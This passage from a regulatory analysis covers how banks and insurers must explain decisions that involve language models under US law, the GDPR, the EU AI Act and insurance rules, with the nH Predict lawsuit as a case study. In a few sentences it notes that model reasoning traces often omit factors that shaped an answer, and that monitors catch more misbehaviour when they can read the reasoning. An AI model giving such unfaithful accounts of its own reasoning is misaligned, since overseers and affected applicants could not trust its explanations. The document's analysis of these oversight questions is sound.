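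The framework does not change the notice duty. According to Morrison Foerster, it states that AI does not alter a bank's legal obligations, but that AI's complexity and opacity may make an outcome harder to explain. Better Markets' complaint that the OCC had neglected refusals without clear reasons is understandable, since the framework acknowledges the difficulty but prescribes no remedy. But an examiner who finds a vague or false notice can already object to it under Regulation B.

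State-chartered banks may face different questions. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that the state regulators' umbrella group had published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, including many well below the $30 billion mark in the federal guidance.

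## European rules: explanations to individuals and logs of AI systems

When a bank in the European Union refuses a loan, the applicant can demand an explanation under data protection law and, since 20 November 2026, under consumer credit law. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, adds duties concerning logs, instructions and explanations, but most of them will not apply to banks until 2 December 2027. These laws refer to "the logic involved", "logs" and the "main elements of the decision", but none mentions a reasoning trace. The EU's Court of Justice has so far interpreted only "the logic involved".

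### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A bank may still decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. When the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the applicant ask for a person to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

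If an applicant asks, Article 15(1)(h) requires the bank to disclose that it made an automated decision, provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and likely consequences. The bank normally has one month to answer and can take two more if the request is complex.

The scope of both articles depends on the word "solely". If a loan officer really makes the decision and uses the model's output only as advice, Article 22 does not apply, and it is doubtful whether the applicant can demand an explanation of the model's logic.

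The Court of Justice limited this way of avoiding the rules on 7 December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A lender had refused a loan to a German applicant, known as OQ, after receiving a poor assessment from the credit agency SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and would not say which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions.

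The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also wanted to close a gap, because if only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, only the lender would have owed an explanation, and it didn't have the information SCHUFA held.

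A bank that rents a language model is in a similar position to OQ's lender, because another company holds most of the information about how the model reached its recommendation. But SCHUFA produced scores for its own business, whereas a model provider usually processes the bank's files on the bank's instructions. So the bank, not the provider, must normally answer the applicant.

SCHUFA probably matters more when a loan officer approves the model's recommendations. The case concerned two separate companies, but a court could well apply the same reasoning inside one bank and treat the recommendation as the decision if officers almost always follow it. A bank that relies on human approval to stay outside Article 22 would need figures on how often its officers disagree with the model.

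### What counts as a meaningful explanation

In the second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked for the logic behind the result. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it, and an Austrian court later found that the company had not explained enough. When CK tried to have that ruling enforced, a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

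The Court answered on 27 February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data to produce the credit profile. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, and must let the person understand which of their data the company used and how. The Court held that a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step would not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company must provide the explanation even if its system is complex.

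The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose the applicant from the earlier example earns €5,000 a month, has debt payments of €2,300, and applies to a bank in Vienna with the same 40% limit. The bank could say that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €5,750 or had debt payments of €2,000. The bank can calculate these figures if ordinary software applies the limit, but if a language model makes the recommendation, the bank has to find them by running the model repeatedly with different figures.

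A reasoning trace of several thousand tokens is close to the detailed description of every step that the Court rejected, so a bank that only sent the applicant the trace would probably not have met its duty. The words "actually applied" also rule out guesswork. An employee who writes a plausible justification from the lending policy is describing how the model should have assessed the file, which may differ from how it did. Using the trace would not remove that risk, since traces often omit factors that influenced the answer.

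The Court also ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much to disclose. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would endanger a business secret. A bank therefore cannot end a dispute by replying that the model provider treats the reasoning as confidential. But it cannot hand over a trace it never received, and the authority would not be able to read an encrypted reasoning block either.

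Article 15 also gives applicants the right to obtain a copy of the personal data the bank is processing. In Nowak (C-434/16), the Court held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a reasoning summary that describes an applicant's income as unreliable is probably the applicant's personal data. A bank that stores such summaries should expect to disclose them on request, including any mistakes in them. It is unsettled whether the bank would also have to ask the provider to decrypt a stored block.

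### Consumer credit since November 2026

The Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, largely avoids the argument about "solely" because Article 18 applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment of a consumer "involves" automated processing of personal data. Using a model only to read the payslips is enough to trigger it. Member states have had to apply their national laws implementing the directive since 20 November 2026. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages.

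The consumer can ask the bank for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their view and ask the bank to review the assessment and the decision. If the bank refuses the loan, it must tell the consumer without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also tell them about their right to a human assessment and how to contest the outcome.

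No judgment yet explains what "logic" means in this directive. The Court would probably follow Dun & Bradstreet, because the wording and purpose are similar. The consumer would then be entitled to an intelligible account but not to a trace. The right to a review may be harder for banks to satisfy. The employee conducting it needs the documents the model received and a way to check its figures, and the model's conclusion alone provides neither.

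The GDPR may change, as the European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital law. Under the original draft, a bank could rely on the contract to justify a fully automated decision even if a person could have made that decision instead. Companies could also refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data, and banks might try to use this against rejected applicants who are preparing a lawsuit. The draft did not change the wording of Article 15(1)(h). Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reported for the law firm DAC Beachcroft that the proposal was still before the European Parliament in August 2026 and that amendments published in late July pointed to further negotiations.

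### When a bank's system is high-risk

Most of the AI Act's requirements for banks apply only to *high-risk AI systems*, a legal category that carries duties on documentation, logging and oversight. Annex III lists the uses that put a system in this category. Point 5(b) covers systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those for detecting financial fraud. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

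The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets these entries. Having a human make the decision does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because only the system's intended purpose counts. The Act exempts some systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, but recommending an outcome in a specific case goes beyond preparation. The exemptions also exclude any system that profiles people, which includes evaluating someone's economic situation, so a language model that assesses loan files is very unlikely to qualify for one.

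Applied to a loan process, the draft gives these results:

| Part of the process | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that recommends refusing a consumer loan | Yes | It evaluates creditworthiness, even if an officer decides |
| Payslip reader that supplies figures to an AI credit score | Yes, as part of the whole | The parts jointly influence the decision |
| Separate tool that only sorts documents into fixed folders | Probably not | It performs a narrow procedural task |
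| Tool that looks for forged payslips | No | The fraud exception applies, even if the credit assessment uses the result |
| Tool that manages complaints after a refusal | No, unless it reassesses the applicant | It belongs to a separate stage |
| Tool that assesses a company's accounts | No | Point 5(b) covers only natural persons |

How the rules treat a payslip reader depends partly on the design of the whole loan system. The Act lists turning documents into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, but a bank cannot avoid the rules by splitting its loan system into parts that look harmless. The draft is less clear about sole traders. It counts them as natural persons, but its examples of tools outside the category include one that scores the owner of an unincorporated business from business data alone.

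The draft also excludes systems that calculate a bank's capital requirements from point 5(b), as long as the bank does not use the same system to score applicants. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) welcomed such clarifications but thought them unlikely to resolve many of the financial sector's difficulties. The exclusion may help less than it seems to, because under EU banking law, banks that use their own risk ratings to calculate capital requirements are expected to rely on those ratings when they approve credit.

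The guidelines are still a draft, and in August Kowalski expected the final version by the end of 2026. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When the bank is the provider

The AI Act divides duties between two roles. The *provider under the AI Act* develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system. A model provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI is not necessarily the provider under the AI Act. If a bank writes its own loan-assessment software around a rented model, the bank is both the provider and the deployer of the finished system.

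A bank can also become the provider by changing an existing product's purpose. If it starts assessing borrowers with a general office assistant that was not high-risk, Article 25 makes the bank responsible as provider. The article also governs what help the bank can then expect from its supplier.

The company that sells the assistant may already be the provider of a high-risk system, depending on how it describes the product. Under the European Commission's draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its documentation and marketing present it as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material shows the product assessing borrowers.

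These roles determine who must keep the logs. When the bank is the provider under the AI Act, the company behind the model supplies only a component, so the Act's duty on providers to store logs does not apply to that company, even though the trace would be on its servers.

### Whether a log includes the reasoning

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 12*, the logs must capture events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has substantially changed, to the provider's monitoring of the system after release, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. The level of traceability must suit the system's purpose.

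appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act does not list the data a credit system must log. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Even these logs do not have to include the calculations between the input and the match.

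Article 12 requires the system to record relevant events but leaves the provider to choose how. Logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors can probably satisfy it, at least for a loan system whose figures an officer can check against the file. There is still a reasonable argument for including reasoning traces. If the purpose of a log is to reveal risks, the trace is among the most relevant records a system produces, because OpenAI's own tests found that monitors catch far more misbehaviour when they can read the reasoning.

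*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, also argues that this usual list is too short, but for a different reason. It attributes many serious failures to the way people and systems work together, for example when nobody knows who delegated what to whom, or when the person responsible for oversight does not carry it out. It proposes an "interaction trace" of this shared work, which a model's hidden reasoning would not document. For the officer who approves hundreds of recommendations a day, a record of how long each file was open might reveal more than the model's reasoning would.

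A technical standard could settle the question, because the Act presumes that systems built to an official harmonised standard meet the requirements that standard covers. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one such standard, on quality management. The others, including any on logging, were still in development.

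Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26) must keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Data protection law can change this period, and it also prevents a bank from keeping applicants' data indefinitely. Banks store the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires them to keep, often for much longer than six months.

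The phrase "under their control" excludes a trace that the bank never received. It is less clear whether the phrase covers an encrypted reasoning block. The bank has the file and can delete it, but cannot use it to identify a risk or monitor the system, which are the reasons for keeping logs. As in the United States, a cautious bank would store the block anyway, but should not count it towards meeting Article 12.

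### Instructions and impact assessments

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions for use must describe the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and oversight measures. Where relevant, they must also describe any features that help explain the output and how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs. A bank that builds its own system must write these instructions for its own staff.

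The blogger briitoeknee goes too far in claiming, on the basis of this article, that encrypted reasoning makes compliance impossible. If a system recommends refusal because debt payments are 46% of income and cites the payslip and the loan statements, an officer can interpret the recommendation and check it without the reasoning trace. If the system returns only "refuse", the officer cannot do this, but the bank could design the system to cite its evidence. Hidden reasoning is a more serious obstacle where the model makes a judgement that no document can confirm, such as whether an applicant's explanation for a missed payment is credible. The bank may then have to stop using the model for that judgement.

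Article 26 requires deployers to follow a high-risk system's instructions, assign oversight to competent people and monitor the system. They must also tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them. The European Commission's *Article 26* includes a concession for banks, which fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law.

Before first using a high-risk credit system, a bank must also assess its impact on fundamental rights under Article 27. The assessment describes how and how often the bank will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do them, how people will oversee it, and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. The bank must notify the authority of the results. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, lets the bank refer to the matching parts of its data protection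 impact assessment instead of repeating them (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The bank writes the assessment before the system has decided any real case, so traces don't belong in it. But the bank can use the harms it identifies to choose which tests to run, such as changing the applicant's surname and comparing the results.

### The right to explanation in Article 86

Article 86 gives a person affected by a bank's decision a right to an explanation if the bank based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, the bank, as the deployer, must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the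 main elements of the decision.

For the refused applicant, the "main elements" of the decision would be the debt payments, the income the bank counted and the limit in its policy. The phrase does not describe a reasoning trace well. To explain the system's role, the bank would say, for instance, that a language model read the documents and recommended refusal, and that an officer confirmed it after checking the income figure. The bank would find this information in its own records, not in the model's reasoning.

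Article 86 gives a right to an explanation only where other EU law does not already provide one. The Consumer Credit Directive now does so for most consumer loans, so Article 86 will matter most for mortgages, which that directive excludes. If a model recommends refusing a mortgage and an officer genuinely weighs the recommendation before agreeing, the decision is not solely automated, and the applicant may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR. Article 86 would give the applicant that right because it does not require the decision to be fully automated.

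### The postponed dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulation cites late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons.

The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 12, 13, 19, 26 and 27. Article 86, which gives individuals a right to an explanation, is in a later chapter. The law firm Steptoe notes that dates the regulation did not specifically amend stay the same, and the Future of Life Institute still lists Article 86 as applying from 2 August 2026, so the right is formally already in force.

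Article 86 is unlikely to help anyone refused credit before December 2027, because it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An applicant could reply that the reasons for the delay do not apply, because Annex III already lists credit scoring and a bank needs no technical standard to explain a refusal.

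The second obstacle is harder to overcome. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to companies whose high-risk systems were on the market or in service before the new date, 2 December 2027, only if the design changes significantly from that date on. This rule covers every high-risk system that a bank uses before then. Read literally, it means an applicant could not use Article 86 against any private bank before that date. No court has ruled on the point.

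### Older systems after 2027

Article 111(2) will continue to exempt older systems after the rules take effect. If a bank puts a credit system into service in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the Act's high-risk duties will not apply to it and, on a literal reading, neither will Article 86. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the date of the first unit counts, so a software company that lawfully sold one copy before the deadline can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

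Two applicants refused by different banks in 2028 could have different rights because one bank's software is a few months older. The difference will be smaller for consumer loans, where the directive applies to both old and new systems.

Banks that rent language models may not keep this protection for long, because they have to switch models whenever the provider retires the old one. The protection ends when a system's design changes significantly, but the Act does not define a significant change. Replacing a model with a slightly corrected version might not count, but replacing it with one that reasons differently and recommends different outcomes probably should. A bank that wants to rely on Article 111(2) would need test results from before and after each change of model to show that the change was not significant.

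### What banking supervisors already expect

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes common rules and guidelines for bank supervision in the EU, compared the AI Act with banking and payments law in November 2025. It focused on credit scoring and found no significant contradictions, although banks and supervisors might need to do some work to combine the two sets of rules. It saw no immediate need for new guidelines.

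The European Banking Authority's 2020 guidelines on granting loans already apply to automated models in credit decisions. Under these guidelines, banks should understand a model's method, data, assumptions and limitations, and make its inputs and outputs traceable and auditable. A bank that rents a language model can trace the inputs and outputs from its own records, but understanding the method is much harder when the provider discloses neither the reasoning nor most of the model's design. The postponement of the AI Act gives banks no extra time to meet this part of the guidelines.

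## Insurers: underwriting, pricing and refused claims

US insurers have to tell customers little about why they refused cover or charged more for it. They have to disclose far more when they refuse to pay for treatment under an employer's health plan, because the patient can then demand copies of everything generated while making the decision. This right comes closer to covering a model's reasoning than any US credit rule does.

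### When a higher premium requires a notice

The ECOA covers credit, so its duty to state principal reasons does not bind insurers. Their main federal notice duty comes from the FCRA, which requires an insurer to give an adverse action notice when it relies wholly or partly on a consumer report to refuse or cancel a policy, reduce cover or charge more. Consumer reports include credit files and the claims histories and driving records that specialist agencies sell.

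A new customer has no earlier premium to compare, but in Safeco v. Burr (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a first quote counts as an increase if it is higher than it would have been without the credit report. If a motor insurer would quote $900 without looking at the applicant's credit, and the report raises the quote to $1,020, the insurer must give the applicant a notice. It doesn't have to give one if the report lowers the quote to $880, even though an applicant with excellent credit would pay $800.

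An insurer with a pricing formula can find the $900 by replacing the credit score with a neutral value. If a language model assessed the application, the insurer has to run the model several times without the credit report. Language models probably set few premiums directly, since most states make motor and home insurers file their rates. But a model that reads an application and puts the driver in a higher risk class still raises the premium.

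The FCRA notice names the agency that supplied the report and explains how to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. Insurers must disclose credit scores in the same way as lenders do. The notice does not have to say why the insurer considers the applicant a poor risk, but more than a dozen states require insurers to give specific reasons for an adverse underwriting decision, either in the notice or on request.

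### What state regulators want on file

The states handle most insurance supervision in the United States, and their regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on how insurers should apply existing law to their use of AI, and about half the states had issued a version of it by 2025. The bulletin is neither a model law nor a regulation, as InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* points out.

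Under the bulletin, an insurer should have a written programme that covers who is responsible for its AI systems, how it tests them for errors and unfair discrimination, and how it checks the data and models it buys. Contracts with suppliers should, where appropriate, give the insurer audit rights and require the supplier to cooperate with regulators. An examiner can ask for all of this, along with an inventory of systems and the test results. The bulletin does not call for a record of a model's intermediate steps.

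Regulators in 12 states began piloting a more detailed questionnaire in March 2026. Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, a law firm's guide for insurers, lists its four parts:

- Exhibit A measures how much the insurer uses AI.
- Exhibit B covers governance, as a narrative or a checklist.
- Exhibit C asks for details of high-risk systems.
- Exhibit D asks about the data behind the models.

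In NAIC's *Combined Comments AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0*, one industry association wanted Exhibit D removed, calling it an "overly burdensome manual process" with unclear and very broad questions. An insurer that rents a language model would also struggle to answer any question about training data, because model providers disclose little about theirs. The law firm Fenwick, in *NAIC expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool pilot program to 12 states*, expected the NAIC to adopt a revised version of the tool in November 2026. That left little time, since the pilot's company surveys were due to run until 30 September, according to Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook*.

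New York's insurance regulator addressed the use of AI and outside consumer data in underwriting and pricing in its Circular Letter No. 7 of July 2024. An insurer should first test whether either one puts a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage. If so, the insurer needs a legitimate, lawful and fair reason for using it, and must then look for a less discriminatory alternative. When an insurer refuses cover or charges more, the reasons it gives should include all the information it relied on and the source of that information. It may not justify vague reasons by pointing to a vendor's proprietary algorithm, an excuse that insurers could otherwise use when an AI's reasoning is hidden.

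Colorado's rules rest on a 2021 law against unfair discrimination through outside consumer data and the models that use it. They first applied to life insurers, and the state extended them to private motor and health insurers in 2025. Insurers must keep an inventory of their data sources and models, track versions, and document the reasons for changes. The inventory is less exact if it lists a model's name without a date. Insurers must also give customers the information they need to take meaningful action after an adverse decision. For example, a driver who is told that the insurer counted a 2024 accident could dispute the decision if someone else caused the accident.

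### Models that nobody can fully explain

In its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) sets out what an insurer should do when it cannot explain a model. EIOPA works to make insurance supervision consistent across the EU. The opinion interprets existing insurance law for national supervisors and creates no new requirements. It excludes systems that are high-risk under the AI Act, including those for pricing life and health insurance. It covers motor and home pricing and, it seems, most claims decisions, including those of health insurers.

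An insurer first assesses how much harm a system could do, based on factors such as the number of customers affected, the sensitivity of the data and how far the system acts alone. It then chooses controls to match. EIOPA accepts that the outputs of some systems that process text, images or video cannot be fully explained. If there is no suitable alternative, the insurer may compensate with other measures, such as stricter data governance or human oversight.

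This concession applies only where there is no good alternative. A language model that reads surgeons' letters might qualify, because conventional software does the job badly. A language model that prices motor policies probably would not, because insurers have formulas that do the same work and are easier to explain. Human oversight also compensates for little if reviewers approve decisions as a matter of routine.

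Insurers remain responsible for systems they buy. Where a supplier's intellectual property rights hinder an explanation, EIOPA suggests contract clauses, external audits, and the insurer's own testing and monitoring. An insurer whose model provider withholds the reasoning is in this position, and none of these measures requires the reasoning trace for every decision.

### Refusing an operation under an employer's health plan

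The insurer from the earlier example has refused to pay for a back operation. If the patient is covered through a private employer in the United States, the refusal notice must meet a federal regulation, 29 CFR 2560.503-1 (eCFR, *Claims procedure*, as of July 2026). The plan normally has 15 days to decide on treatment requested in advance, and may extend this once by another 15. In urgent cases it has 72 hours.

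The notice must state the specific reasons for the refusal and the plan provisions behind them, in language the patient can understand. It must also explain how to appeal and what further information would help. If the plan relied on an internal rule, guideline or protocol, the notice must include it or offer a free copy. A refusal on grounds of medical necessity needs an explanation of the clinical judgement, applied to this patient, or an offer to provide one. The core of an adequate notice could read:

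> We cannot approve your back operation. Section 8.3 of your plan covers it only after an adequate course of physiotherapy. Our guideline sets this at six sessions, and your records show four. You can send us records of any other sessions. If you ask, we will send you the guideline and a fuller explanation of our clinical judgement, free of charge.

A clinician can write this from the plan, the guideline and the medical notes. But the duty to disclose internal criteria may cover more than insurers expect. If an insurer has no written guideline but instructs the model to treat fewer than six sessions as inadequate, that instruction looks very much like an internal rule the plan relied on, so the patient should be able to get a copy of that part of the prompt.

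The patient has at least 180 days to appeal. Someone else must then review the claim without deferring to the first decision, and must consult a suitably trained health professional if the refusal involved a medical judgement. If the insurer uses the same language model for the appeal and leaves the first recommendation in the file, the model may repeat it. Young's tests suggest that the model's reasoning would often not mention this influence, so the reviewer might not notice it. An insurer that wants a fresh review should remove the first recommendation from what the model receives.

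### Whether the reasoning is a claim document

A patient who asks is entitled to free copies of all documents, records and other information relevant to the claim. Under the regulation, relevant information includes anything the plan relied on and anything "submitted, considered, or generated" in the course of the decision, even if no one relied on it.

A reasoning summary fits these words well. The model provider's software generates it while the insurer is deciding, and the insurer receives a readable copy. In a 2021 letter, the US Department of Labor rejected an insurer's reason for withholding a recording of a telephone call with a claimant. The insurer had said that it made such recordings for quality assurance and did not use them to administer claims. Insurers might similarly say that they keep reasoning summaries only to check the software's quality. The department answered that the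 purpose of the recording did not matter, and that quality assurance even supported disclosure, because the regulation also covers records showing that a plan followed its own safeguards. It added that relevant information need not be on paper.

The letter supports disclosure less strongly than it appears to, because the recording captured a conversation with the claimant. An insurer could compare a model's intermediate text to a reviewer's passing thoughts, which no plan has to disclose, although the summary, unlike those thoughts, is a document. Courts have also disagreed about how literally to read the definition. In *Kruk v. Metropolitan Life Insurance*, a disability case, the judge followed the plain words, declined to follow earlier contrary decisions, and ordered the insurer to produce any internal guidance covered by the regulation. That ruling concerned a different part of the definition,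 but a judge who read the word "generated" as literally would very probably include a summary.

It is harder to say whether the insurer must disclose the encrypted reasoning block. The argument for disclosure is that the block was also created during the decision, the insurer has a copy, and the regulation does not require a record to be useful. The argument against is that a file neither the insurer nor the patient can read hardly counts as information and would not help anyone prepare an appeal. The patient might answer that "reasonable access" means asking the provider to decrypt it, and the insurer could respond that it cannot give access it does not have. No court appears to have decided the point. The simplest course is for the insurer to disclose that the block exists and include a copy if the patient asks for the full file.

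The trace itself, on the provider's servers, is further out of reach. The insurer generated it only indirectly and never possessed it.

The duty to disclose is stricter for disability claims. If the insurer intends to refuse an appeal, it must send the claimant any new evidence "considered, relied upon, or generated" in connection with the claim, without waiting for a request and early enough for the claimant to respond. The insurer might therefore have to send any summary of the AI's reasoning produced during the appeal. These rules give insurers a reason to switch summaries off, since they don't require a plan to generate one.

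### Clinicians who must decide

Some rules require a clinician to review a refusal, whatever software the insurer uses. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare benefits, mostly to people over 65. Before such a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review the decision. The plan must consider the patient's own history, the treating physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024 the federal agency that runs Medicare said that a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end the care based on that prediction alone.

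California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to health plans and insurers that the state regulates. Under the law, AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that determination. An AI tool that assists with it must not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and the state must be able to inspect the tool. An insurer can show inspectors its prompts, logs and test results, but not reasoning that the model provider keeps encrypted. California could conceivably require more than those records, though the law does not mention intermediate reasoning.

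A doctor's signature on a refusal does not prove that the doctor reviewed the claim. A doctor who signs 60 refusals in an hour spends an average of one minute on each. Access logs are better evidence because they record which documents the doctor opened and when, though a doctor can open a file without reading it. A note in the doctor's own words is stronger evidence, particularly if it mentions a fact from the medical record that the model left out. The treating hospital's record can help check that note, but the insurer has to document its own review.

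By looking across many cases, an insurer can measure things that a single file doesn't show, such as how often each doctor departs from the model's recommendation and how often appeals succeed. If a doctor never disagrees with the model, the model may be excellent or the doctor may not be reading the files. To find out which, the insurer could slip in a few cases with deliberately wrong recommendations and correct any resulting errors before they affect a patient.

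### The nH Predict case

The best-known lawsuit over these questions concerns nH Predict, a tool that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses for patients who leave hospital but still need nursing or rehabilitation. The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates, among other things, how many days the patient will stay in a nursing facility. It is not a language model and writes no reasoning trace, so the lawsuit does not involve hidden reasoning. The lawsuit does show which records a US court considers important when patients say that software replaced doctors.

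The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died. The complaint, filed in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleges that the company used nH Predict to refuse care that its insurance documents promised. Potter, a critic of the industry, also reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days (less than five hours for a single 20-day stay), and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

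The evidence does not support the widely repeated "90% error rate", which also comes from the complaint. About 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, that is 20 appeals and 18 reversals. We can infer almost nothing from these about the other 9,980 refusals, since patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. High reversal rates are also common in Medicare Advantage. Potter cites 2023 figures in which more than 80% of appealed prior authorisation refusals were overturned across all insurers.

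UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict tool refuses anyone care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a two-step process. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. Coordinators use the tool to plan a patient's discharge and to help set the date of the next review.

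That last use matters more than the company implies. If a tool influences when a doctor looks at a case, it can influence when care ends, even if the doctor never sees its estimate. The doctor's notes would not record that influence, but the review schedule and the coordinators' instructions might.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and related claims of bad faith survived. UnitedHealth's insurance documents had stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the court could consider whether the company had followed those terms. UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first exchange of evidence to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins denied the request in September 2025.

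On 9 March 2026 the same judge ordered the company to hand over at least part of what the plaintiffs had requested in each of the seven categories (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026).

| Subject | UnitedHealth must disclose | It need not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | How it works, its goals, whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians, and who developed it | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
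| Claims practice | Policies and training for skilled nursing facilities since 2017 | Documents on types of facility where it does not use the tool |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle such claims, and projected savings | The value, revenue and profits of the whole business |
| Investigations | Government investigations of the tool, or of AI in such claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
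| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's work on the tool, and its members' names | Nothing in this category |
| Individual refusals | The staff involved in ending cover for 300 patients | The staff involved in every case |

The judge wanted evidence from before July 2019, when UnitedHealth began using the tool, because a change in practice could be informative. She cited a Senate investigation that found the company's refusal rate for such claims more than doubled after that date. The rise fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth began managing these claims at the same time, so it is unclear from the figures how much of the rise was due to the tool and how much to the new manager.

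Most of what the company must disclose concerns people: what staff learned in training, what the company rewarded, and who supervised the software. The judge left out the source code and data because they were not relevant to a broken promise about who decides. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026), a law firm's advice to insurers, also links the scope of the order to that promise. A court hearing a similar case about a language model might therefore not need the model's reasoning either. It could well need the reasoning if the patient claimed that the model had misread the medical record, because a reasoning trace is closer to a record of one patient's case than source code is.

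UnitedHealth received an extra month, until 29 April, to produce the documents. The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that customers paid too much for policies that promised decisions by clinicians. UnitedHealth wanted to use the filed-rate doctrine as a defence, which can bar customers from challenging prices that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs objected that the company was more than a year late in raising it. On 1 September the judge allowed the defence, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026), and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts.

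The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected customers, and says the case should be ready for trial in December 2027. The judge asked both sides in September to propose new dates, so either deadline may have moved. The court has not yet ruled on whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of its physicians.

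## Hospitals: clinical advice and the patient record

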